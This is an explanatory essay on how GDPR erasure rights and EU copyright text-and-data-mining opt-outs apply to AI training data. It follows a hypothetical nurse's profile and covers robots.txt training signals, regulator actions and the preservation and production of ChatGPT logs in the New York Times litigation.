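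Article 11 of the GDPR can exempt a controller from erasure requests, whatever compliance would cost. If a controller's purposes do not require it to identify people, it need not keep or obtain extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person's rights under Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless they supply enough information to be identified.

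The rule makes sense for datasets because, without it, a developer that had removed names to protect people would have to keep a list of those names to answer requests. The CNIL extends the rule to models. It accepts that a developer may be able to demonstrate that it cannot identify people within its model, unless the presence of a person's data is obvious, but it expressly limits this position to the current state of the art.

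Graßhoff and colleagues call this a dangerous loophole if authorities read it too broadly. Almost any developer of a large language model could truthfully say that it cannot locate a person in the weights, and the right to erasure would then do little against the models that hold the most data. The rule could also reward carelessness, because a developer that never indexed its crawl will find it easier to plead ignorance than one that did. But Graßhoff and colleagues also see a difficulty with a narrow reading. Article 11 might itself excuse developers from attacking their own models to look for one person, and such attacks can expose other people's data.

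The loophole is limited because the controller has to prove that it cannot identify the person, and the person can defeat that argument by providing information. If the nurse gives her name and the profile's address and full text, the developer can hardly claim that it does not know whom to look for, though it may still say that its tests found nothing. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object in Article 21. This probably helps her little, because under Article 12(2) a controller that shows it cannot identify a person may also refuse to act on an objection.

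### Models further down the chain

Even if the developer retrains, other companies may still hold the old model. Two GDPR provisions deal with this, and which one applies depends on how the developer distributed the model.

| Distribution | What the developer owes after an erasure |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model on its own servers and sells access | Updates its own copy; nobody else has one |
| Supplies the model to particular companies | Notifies each of them, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) |
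| Publishes the weights | Takes reasonable steps to inform other controllers, allowing for technology and cost (Article 17(2)) |

Both articles require the developer to notify other companies, but neither requires it to recall its old model. Where a developer has contracts with its customers, the CNIL suggests that it also send them the updated model and, if necessary, oblige them to use only a recent version. For shared datasets, it recommends a licence that requires re-users to carry out erasures too. Neither suggestion helps much with published weights. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and think it nearly impossible to inform everyone. They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like that of ordinary software, although large files and weak enforcement would make this difficult.

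Derived models are even harder to reach. Suppose the software firm built its applicant-ranking tool on the old model and sold it to a recruitment agency, which adapted it again. The developer probably knows only the firm, so the message has to pass from each company to the next, and it stops at the first one that ignores it or has lost track of its customers.

A company that gets the message still cannot just swap in the new weights, because it built its own model from the old ones. It would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the retrained model. If it merged several models, it may not know which of them contained the nurse's data. Sending a new version to everyone who still has the old one might also expose the people it was supposed to protect. Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks in which someone who could query a model before and after unlearning used the difference to reconstruct the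 deleted data.

If the nurse instead writes to the recruitment agency because its bot is the one she talked to, the agency can erase her data from its own model. But her data will remain in the models that one was built on, and in everything else built on them.

### What regulators have done

If the developer refuses, the nurse can complain to a data protection authority. The EDPB counts more than 500 final decisions on erasure in the register of cross-border cases, more than on any other topic. Authorities have much less experience with generative AI. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), European authorities have issued only one final decision about the launch of generative AI services, and a court has annulled it.

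That decision came from the Italian authority, which in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training its models without a legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, before the fine, so the Italian authority should have passed the case to the Irish one. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, and the Irish authority will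 presumably have to.

Even if the order had survived, it would have done little for someone in the nurse's position, because a fine and a publicity campaign don't remove personal data from a model. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had more practical effect. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, has mostly worked by persuasion. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with better objection forms and output filtering. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*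 (September 2026) describes voluntary supervision, separate from formal inquiries, that aims to change products before processing begins. It has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and have now committed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. Keeping the messages out of training is much easier than removing them afterwards, but it does not help people whose data are already in a model.

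Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that in October the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), obtained changes or promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, including clearer information and stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights. X and xAI were left out because the ICO was already investigating them, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. That article also quotes the ICO's admission that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, which it is raising with the government. Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), a consultant's summary,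 lists removing data from an already trained model among the problems that the ICO accepts are still open.

Authorities outside Europe have gone further and ordered companies to destroy whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over its use of customers' pictures for face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected unlawfully from children. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for a payment. Alipay had built it on data that Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had passed on without its users' consent.

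Destroying a model removes everyone's data without anyone having to work out whose data it contains. It suits a narrow-purpose model trained on data the company should never have had. An authority seems very unlikely to order it for a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users because of one profile in a local newspaper.

No data protection authority appears to have ordered unlearning, which would require a company to remove particular people's data from a model but let it keep the rest. The closest order is the Munich court's copyright judgment against OpenAI over the nine song lyrics, which leaves the method to OpenAI. An authority that ordered unlearning would also need to check that the company had complied, and Graßhoff and colleagues find that there is no standard way to do so.

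## Copyright opt-outs before and after training

A developer can answer the nurse's erasure request by arguing that compliance would cost too much, but cost doesn't affect whether it needed the newspaper's permission to copy its profile of her. The developer needed permission if the newspaper had opted out in time and in a valid form, so the disputes are about form and timing. Without such an opt-out, the developer could copy the article for free.

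### What Article 4 permits

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends, and commercial developers can use it too. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* interprets Article 4 as allowing mining for "all imaginable purposes".

The developer must have lawful access to the work. Under Recital 18, reprinted in W3C's *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive*, this includes works that rightholders have made available to the public online, so a newspaper page without a paywall qualifies.

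An opt-out under Article 4(3) must take an appropriate form, "such as machine-readable means" for online content. The recital gives a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, although most are written in ordinary prose. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled on this point in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. The photographer relied on a picture agency's terms, written in plain English. The court was not satisfied that software could have interpreted them in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. That defence would be harder for a developer crawling in 2026, because its own model can interpret written terms.

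Article 4(2) lets developers keep their copies for as long as mining requires, but does not say when that ends. Article 3, a separate exception, lets universities, libraries and museums keep copies for scientific research, including to verify results, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 has no equivalent permission, so a commercial developer that keeps its crawl only to check old results has a weak legal basis for doing so.

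The safest course under Article 4(2) is therefore to delete the crawl when training ends, but the developer then cannot retrain the model on the crawl with the nurse's profile removed. It could argue that possible retraining is a mining purpose, but then it would never have to delete anything.

### The AI Act and the code of practice

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for obeying copyright opt-outs. According to Recital 106, this duty applies to every provider that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it did the copying. That matters because copyright law is territorial and much training takes place in the United States. However, recitals only explain a law and do not create duties by themselves.

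The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, turns the duty into practical steps. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that most of the largest American and European developers signed it, though Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and to keep their crawlers off sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt, as well as other machine-readable signals that a standards organisation has adopted or that rightholders and developers have generally agreed on in EU-level talks. Signatories also commit to safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point for complaints.

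Signing the code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. The opt-out commitments also apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A signatory that downloads a dataset someone else scraped has to assess for itself whether its use is lawful.

### Robots.txt and the new training signal

Each group of lines in a robots.txt file names a crawler and lists the paths it should avoid. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

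A publisher also has to know the name of every crawler it wants to keep out. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the news-industry standards body IPTC reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked Common Crawl's CCBot and 38.5% blocked ByteDance's Bytespider. A publisher that leaves out a name can also lose its legal protection. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that Dutch publishers could not rely on a robots.txt file that blocked a few named AI crawlers, because it did not block the news-monitoring service they were suing.

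Another difficulty is that robots.txt controls which crawlers may visit, and one crawler may collect pages for several uses. A newspaper that blocks Google's main crawler to avoid AI training also disappears from Google's search results. To work around this, Google lets publishers refuse Gemini training by disallowing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, which doesn't block any crawler.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a version of this idea that works across companies. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, describes the draft specification, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote. Instead of a crawler's name, the publisher enters a "policy token" that stands for a use:

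```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /weather/
```

The newspaper uses these lines to refuse AI training on everything except its weather pages. The rule with the longest matching path applies, as in any robots.txt file, so "/weather/" overrides "/". The draft adds no new commands or grammar, and a publisher can add the group without rewriting its existing rules.

| Company | When it will honour the signal |
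|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027, as it crawls; its older NoArchive and NoCache opt-outs lapse on 1 March |
| Google | Aims for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months"; existing crawler controls stay |
| Anthropic | Has started building support; no date |
| Meta | No commitment |

Until these dates pass, the newspaper should keep its old crawler-by-crawler rules. Google's *Changelog* records only an "intention to support" the signal.

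Cooper points out that the signal is not a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, and over 1,000 arrive each year. The IETF's working group on AI preferences has adopted two other drafts. The new signal borrows its definition of AI training from one of them, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). Cooper thinks the support of the four largest search and AI companies might make the signal a standard in practice. Article 4(3) requires only an appropriate, machine-readable reservation, so the newspaper can argue that the signal is already legally valid, whatever the companies' timetables. A developer would presumably reply that no crawler could have been expected to read an unfinished draft.

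Cooper also criticises the signal for not covering search, which two of the four companies dominate, or the pages that chatbots fetch to answer a question. Google will apply the signal to those fetched pages as well, and Microsoft has a separate control for them. Publishers have doubts about enforcement. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for online publishers, who calls the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl.

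The same article cites data showing that the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This figure is less convincing as evidence of neglect, because it works out at roughly 1,000 checks per property per day, and a crawler hardly needs more than one.

### Copies on other people's sites

A robots.txt file applies only to its own site, even when copies of a copyrighted work appear elsewhere. If a news aggregator republishes the nurse's profile, a hospital posts it on its staff page, and a reader pastes it into a forum, the newspaper's robots.txt covers none of these copies. Even if the journalist kept the copyright, she can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt. OpenAI conceded in a 2024 paper for an internet standards workshop that robots.txt is incomplete because many creators do not control the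 websites where their work appears.

The directive leaves unclear whether a reservation on the newspaper's own site covers copies of the profile on other sites. The newspaper can argue that Article 4(3) lets a rightholder reserve "the use of works", so its reservation protects the profile wherever a crawler finds it. The developer can reply that a reservation is not "appropriate" if the developer could not have found it on the page it was copying. This reply seems stronger for the copy on the hospital's page than for one on an aggregator that names and links to the original. If the copy was unauthorised, the newspaper can also dispute that the developer had lawful access.

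Signals attached to the work are meant to close this gap. A photographer can write an opt-out into an image file's metadata, and a book publisher can put one in an e-book. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has a protocol that attaches the creator's statement to a media file. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, is more of a hybrid. A publisher can set it for a whole site or mark single pages, but copies of the text do not carry the mark.

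In *Copyright & AI*, De Champris (2026) opposes both protocols on behalf of the Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. He argues that metadata is easy to alter, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. The association's members would bear the cost of reading these signals, which gives it a reason to object, but he is right about stripping, and pasted text has no metadata to begin with. A register of works would avoid this problem because a developer could look up an article wherever it found the copy, though it would first have to recognise the article.

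### What the Commission has been hearing

The European Commission has two processes under way. In early 2026 it asked which opt-out methods belong on a list of "generally agreed" signals for the code of practice. De Champris reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission postponed the second. He also reports that it did not invite technology trade associations. He wants the Commission to leave the choice to international standards bodies such as the IETF.

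The other process could lead to new law. From 29 September to 3 November, the European Commission ran a consultation on copyright and technology that covered the use of protected works in AI, among other topics (*La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, 2026).

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of the same name, submitted its position on 19 October. In *Key Issues* (2026), it complains that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. It also wants a levy to fund the open information ecosystem, without giving individual rightholders a right to payment.

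*EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had voted in March to call for a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI, showing whether the artist had opted out. The vote does not bind the Commission. The register would go further than the Creative Commons registry because developers would have to disclose individual works.

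Many rightholders object to having to opt out. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, told reporters that the new signal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. That is true, but Article 4 works the same way, so his complaint is really about the directive.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council think tank, gives the most detailed defence of the present system. Biga estimates that unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and that the opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion of that compared with a system in which developers had to obtain permission first. He attributes the difference to the many potential vetoes created by licensing every item separately, which he argues would leave the data unusable. The figures assume that requiring permission would substantially slow AI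 development, which is the point in dispute. Still, Biga and Creative Commons agree that opt-outs need a common machine-readable form.

### When the opt-out arrives

Suppose a developer crawls the newspaper's site on 1 March 2026, trains a model from June to August, and on 1 March 2027 starts training a second model on the same dataset. The newspaper's legal position depends on when it opted out.

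| Opt-out | What the developer has done by then | Position under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Nothing | The crawl needed permission |
| 1 April 2026 | Crawled | The crawl was lawful; the first training run is disputed |
| 1 October 2026 | Crawled and trained one model | Both were lawful; keeping the dataset and the weights is disputed |
| 1 October 2026, before the second model | The same, and is about to reuse the dataset | The new training run probably needs permission |

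If the newspaper opted out in February, the parties can argue only about whether the opt-out was valid and whether it covered this developer's crawler. To settle either question, they need evidence of what the robots.txt file contained on 1 March, and the file may have changed several times since.

For the April opt-out, the developer will say that it made its copy lawfully and that Article 4(2) entitles it to keep the copy for mining. The newspaper will say that Article 4(2) covers only keeping copies, and that training makes new ones when the program cleans the text, converts it to tokens and loads it into memory. Each new copy needs an exception on the day the developer makes it. The wording favours the newspaper on this point. The developer could fall back on the EU's older exception for temporary copies, which the directive leaves intact and which has no opt-out. That exception might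 cover text held in a chip's memory for a fraction of a second, but it is unlikely to cover a tokenised dataset that stays on disk for months.

An opt-out in October comes too late to affect the first model. It limits the Article 4 exception but is not an erasure request, and nothing in the article makes past copying unlawful in retrospect. However, once training is over, the developer has to explain what further mining it is keeping the copies in the dataset for.

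Under the Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the mining exception does not cover copies memorised in a model's weights, so the newspaper could object to them even if it had never opted out. If the exception does cover them, as Szpunar's view of training might suggest, the newspaper can still argue that Article 4(2) allows the developer to keep them only while it is mining, and a chatbot that answers customers is not obviously mining. In either case, the newspaper would first have to show that the model had memorised the article, which it probably couldn't do for one local profile.

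The newspaper is in a much stronger position against the second model, because the developer will make new copies five months after the reservation and its AI Act policy must also cover the new model. But the code's commitments apply to crawling, and this developer is not crawling. Microsoft's promise to honour the new signal "as it crawls" has the same gap, since a page it collected in December 2026 may stay in its datasets until it visits the page again. A developer can close the gap by checking the current signals of every source before each training run, which requires a record of where each page came from.

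No EU court appears to have ruled on an opt-out made after a work was crawled but before it was used for training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright before the Court of Justice, which may give the Court another chance to consider training.

### What rightholders have won elsewhere

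American copyright law has no opt-out. Developers rely on fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in California. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He held that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them was not. How the developer got its copies mattered, as it does under Article 4, although Alsup applied no rule on lawful access.

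Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies derived from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It can keep the books it bought and scanned.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or alter any model. Anthropic said it had not used the pirated files to build any model it had released commercially. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct, granted no licence for future training, and kept any claims about what the models output.

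American courts can go further, because section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets them order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its work. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would retire its existing models once it had launched new ones trained on licensed music.

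Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files, except any that a court order or another legal duty requires it to preserve.

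## Deleting data that must be kept as evidence

Anthropic's settlement needed that exception because a company can be required to delete a file that a court may later want to see. The record-keeping duties rarely cause this conflict, since most require only a description of the data.

### What the record duties require

| Duty | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 11, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including a general description of the training datasets, their origin, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) |
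| AI Act Article 19, high-risk systems | Logs of events that the system records automatically | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| AI Act Article 53(1)(a), general-purpose models | Documentation for regulators, including the type and origin of the data, the number of data points and the filtering methods | No period in the Act; ten years for signatories of the EU's code of practice |
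| AI Act Article 53(1)(d), general-purpose models | A public summary of the training content | No period; the provider updates it after further training |
| GDPR Article 30 | A register of purposes, categories of people and data, recipients and planned deletion dates | No period |
| GDPR Article 5(2) | Whatever the controller needs to demonstrate compliance | No period |

The software firm can write the technical documentation for its applicant-ranking tool without mentioning the nurse, so her erasure request need not affect it. Article 74(12) of the AI Act says national authorities may inspect a high-risk system's training data where they need to, but it does not require the firm to keep the data in case they ask.

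Event logs are different because they contain data about real people. An entry for the ranking tool would probably show which applicant it ranked and when. Article 19 sets the six-month minimum unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, doesn't apply where a legal obligation requires keeping the data, so each law seems to make an exception for the other. The most sensible reading is probably that an applicant can't have the entry erased during the first six months, and that the provider needs a good reason to keep it for longer.

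Proving compliance also creates a small conflict, because the developer has to keep something that identifies the nurse to show that it answered her request. The EDPB's report on erasure recommends that controllers be able to demonstrate each deletion, and the good practices it found include software that generates the proof automatically. A note of her name, the date and the page concerned should be enough, without repeating that she had cancer.

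### Which pages the crawler visited

A page's web address is harder to classify because it both describes the data and links to them. The CNIL expects developers to document their sources well enough to show that they comply, but does not require them to keep every address they scraped. If someone asks where data about them came from, developers have to give only the information they have. How much documentation is enough depends on the case. For example, a company that reuses a medical dataset to train an image-analysis tool has to record where the dataset came from and, if possible, how to contact the organisation that supplied it.

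Rightholders need the record that the CNIL treats as optional. To prove that the developer ignored its 1 April opt-out, the newspaper has to know on which day the crawler copied each page. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary, providers name the largest public datasets they used, the months in which their own crawlers collected data, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper with thousands of articles online is probably on that list, but a photographer with a modest portfolio site probably isn't. If the crawl ran from January to June, even the newspaper cannot tell from the summary whether the crawler copied its pages before or after 1 April.

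Without such a record, the parties have to reconstruct it in court. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), are suing OpenAI in New York. In February 2024 the *Times* asked for a "complete listing of every data sample" in OpenAI's training datasets. That September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, so the publishers' lawyers and experts flew to San Francisco to search them on OpenAI's laptops in a single room. The publishers now say that OpenAI had already run its own searches.

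The CNIL's position does not stop developers from keeping more. If a web address contains the nurse's name, the developer could argue that it needs the address to show that it obeyed copyright opt-outs, as the AI Act requires. But it could keep much less, because a dated copy of each site's robots.txt file and the dates of the crawler's visits would usually show whether the newspaper had opted out in time. For opt-outs attached to individual pictures, the developer would need a record of each picture, perhaps a fingerprint computed from the file.

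### What the GDPR lets a controller keep

Data that someone wants erased may also be evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the newspaper sues the developer for copying its article, and the nurse asks for erasure the same week. Under Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The developer may keep a copy of the profile for the lawsuit but may not continue to train on it, because training does not help its defence.

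The GDPR's right to erasure also does not apply to processing that EU or member-state law requires (Article 17(3)(b)). A German court's order to preserve the crawl would presumably qualify, as would a retention order from the AI Office.

If the possibility of a future lawsuit were enough to invoke the exception for legal claims, the exception would cover almost any data. In its 2018 guidelines on a parallel provision about sending data abroad, the EDPB said that the mere possibility of future proceedings is not enough. Keeping copies as evidence also requires an exception under copyright law, because Article 4(2) of the Copyright Directive allows developers to keep copies only for mining. The EU's 2001 copyright directive permits member states to allow copying for court proceedings but does not require them to.

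Article 18 offers a middle course called restriction, in which the controller keeps the data but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. In practice, the controller might move the data to a separate system that few employees can reach. Restriction is formally a right of the person concerned, and the controller's need for evidence is not among the grounds for it. The EDPB nevertheless treats it as a suitable safeguard when a controller lawfully refuses erasure or needs time to decide whether to erase.

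The nurse might want restriction for her own sake. If she plans to claim compensation, the copy of her profile in the dataset is her best proof that the developer trained on her data. Article 18(1)(c) lets her ask the developer to keep the copy for her claim even though it no longer needs the data. It would be better for her to ask for that first and request erasure after the case ends.

### Retention periods and backups in practice

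Many organisations apply these rules badly. In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 of the nearly 8,000 controllers they contacted answered their questionnaire. The EDPB published the results in February 2026. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions, which some controllers treated as automatic. For instance, some online newspapers cited free expression when refusing to remove names and photographs, but did not document how they had balanced the interests.

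Retention periods confused small organisations in particular. One controller applied the longest period for any of its activities to all of them. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by keeping its datasets for ten years because Article 18 of the AI Act sets that period for documentation.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure without giving a reason, and others waited for the next backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is sometimes unwise, because an organisation hit by ransomware needs an intact copy. It then expects the controller to record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. If the developer's disks fail and it restores last year's crawl, the nurse's profile comes back too, and the developer needs a list of past requests to know to delete it again. The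 EDPB has not yet explained how long data may stay in a backup before the delay becomes undue.

The survey is weak evidence about AI developers. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, many of them local authorities, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years. The authorities that opened formal investigations found most refusals justified.

### Chats that users had deleted

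The publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI also led to a very large order to preserve data, issued outside the EU. The *Times* had sued in December 2023. Under American law, a company is expected to suspend routine deletion once it anticipates a lawsuit. The publishers wanted OpenAI to preserve its output logs, the stored ChatGPT conversations, because they might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

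In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, refused to order wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the deleted chats. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still had not said whether it would keep the chats. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, whether at users' request or because "numerous privacy laws and regulations" called for deletion.

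OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of chats and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, explains why she doubted this. At the January hearing she had described a hypothetical user who gets *Times* articles past the paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If many people do this, the deleted chats contain more of the evidence than those OpenAI kept. She left open whether preserving everything was proportionate, and invited the parties to suggest limits or a way to check whether deleted chats differ from the rest.

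Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 27 May she repeated that the user data would not become public and said the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users want to delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

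The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed not to store their data. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the Edu version for universities, so a student could permanently delete a chat from her university's account but not from her own. OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system, open only to a small legal and security team.

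The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI must keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. That exclusion does not cover accounts linked to some 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, whose logs OpenAI must preserve wherever the users are. A few of those domains are Spanish or British.

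OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The order came in May, so the data presumably starts in April because chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days still existed.

### Handing over the logs

The publishers also wanted to read the chats. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposed sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. The National Law Review reports that she considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a standing court order that limits how the parties may use evidence. Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports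 that he rejected OpenAI's privacy objection.

To remove identifying details, OpenAI's software then made 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reciting protected texts.

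In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI never properly obeyed the preservation order. They say it had to replace over a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had kept deleting while the order was in force. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that it deleted billions of logs. In its reply, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent on producing evidence. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it maintains that it complied with the order to hand over the 20 million chats. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. If the allegation is true, OpenAI carried out some users' deletion requests only by disobeying the preservation order.

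### Whether European law allowed it

If the nurse had pasted her profile into ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day, OpenAI would have had to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court to justify storing the chat. Because the order came from a New York court, OpenAI could not have used it to claim the exception for legal obligations or as its legal basis for storage.

The exception for legal claims gives OpenAI a better argument, because Article 17(3)(e) does not restrict where the claim is pending. Under the EDPB's 2018 guidelines, companies may sometimes send data abroad for American pre-trial discovery, and it would be odd to let them send data for a lawsuit but not keep it for that purpose.

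OpenAI's argument is weak on necessity, because the exception covers only what the lawsuit needs, and nearly all the chats that Europeans deleted that summer had nothing to do with the *Times*. OpenAI could answer that nobody can tell which deleted chats matter without keeping them. But a random sample would have shown whether deleted chats differ from the others, and the publishers later worked with a sample of the logs. If a sample was enough, the GDPR allowed OpenAI to keep only some of the Europeans' deleted chats, while the order required it to keep all of them. For four and a half months, OpenAI probably could not comply fully with both.

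An American judge does not have to give way in such a case. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, though they should consider the other country's interests. Wang never had to weigh the GDPR in detail. She had asked OpenAI what legally prevented it from keeping the chats, and treated the question as answered once OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply.

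Producing logs raises a further problem under the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, unless the GDPR provides another ground for the transfer. The GDPR does allow transfers for legal claims, but again only as far as necessary. Truly anonymous chats fall outside the GDPR, but people tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves, so removing their names does not always hide who they are.

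No European court or authority appears to have decided any of these questions. The October agreement released most of the European chats from preservation before any of them had to rule.

### The deleted book datasets

Authors suing OpenAI in the same New York proceedings are in a dispute with it over training data that it deleted before anyone had sued it. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The plaintiffs' brief, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Class Plaintiffs, 2025), adds that OpenAI consulted its lawyers before deleting them, and that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

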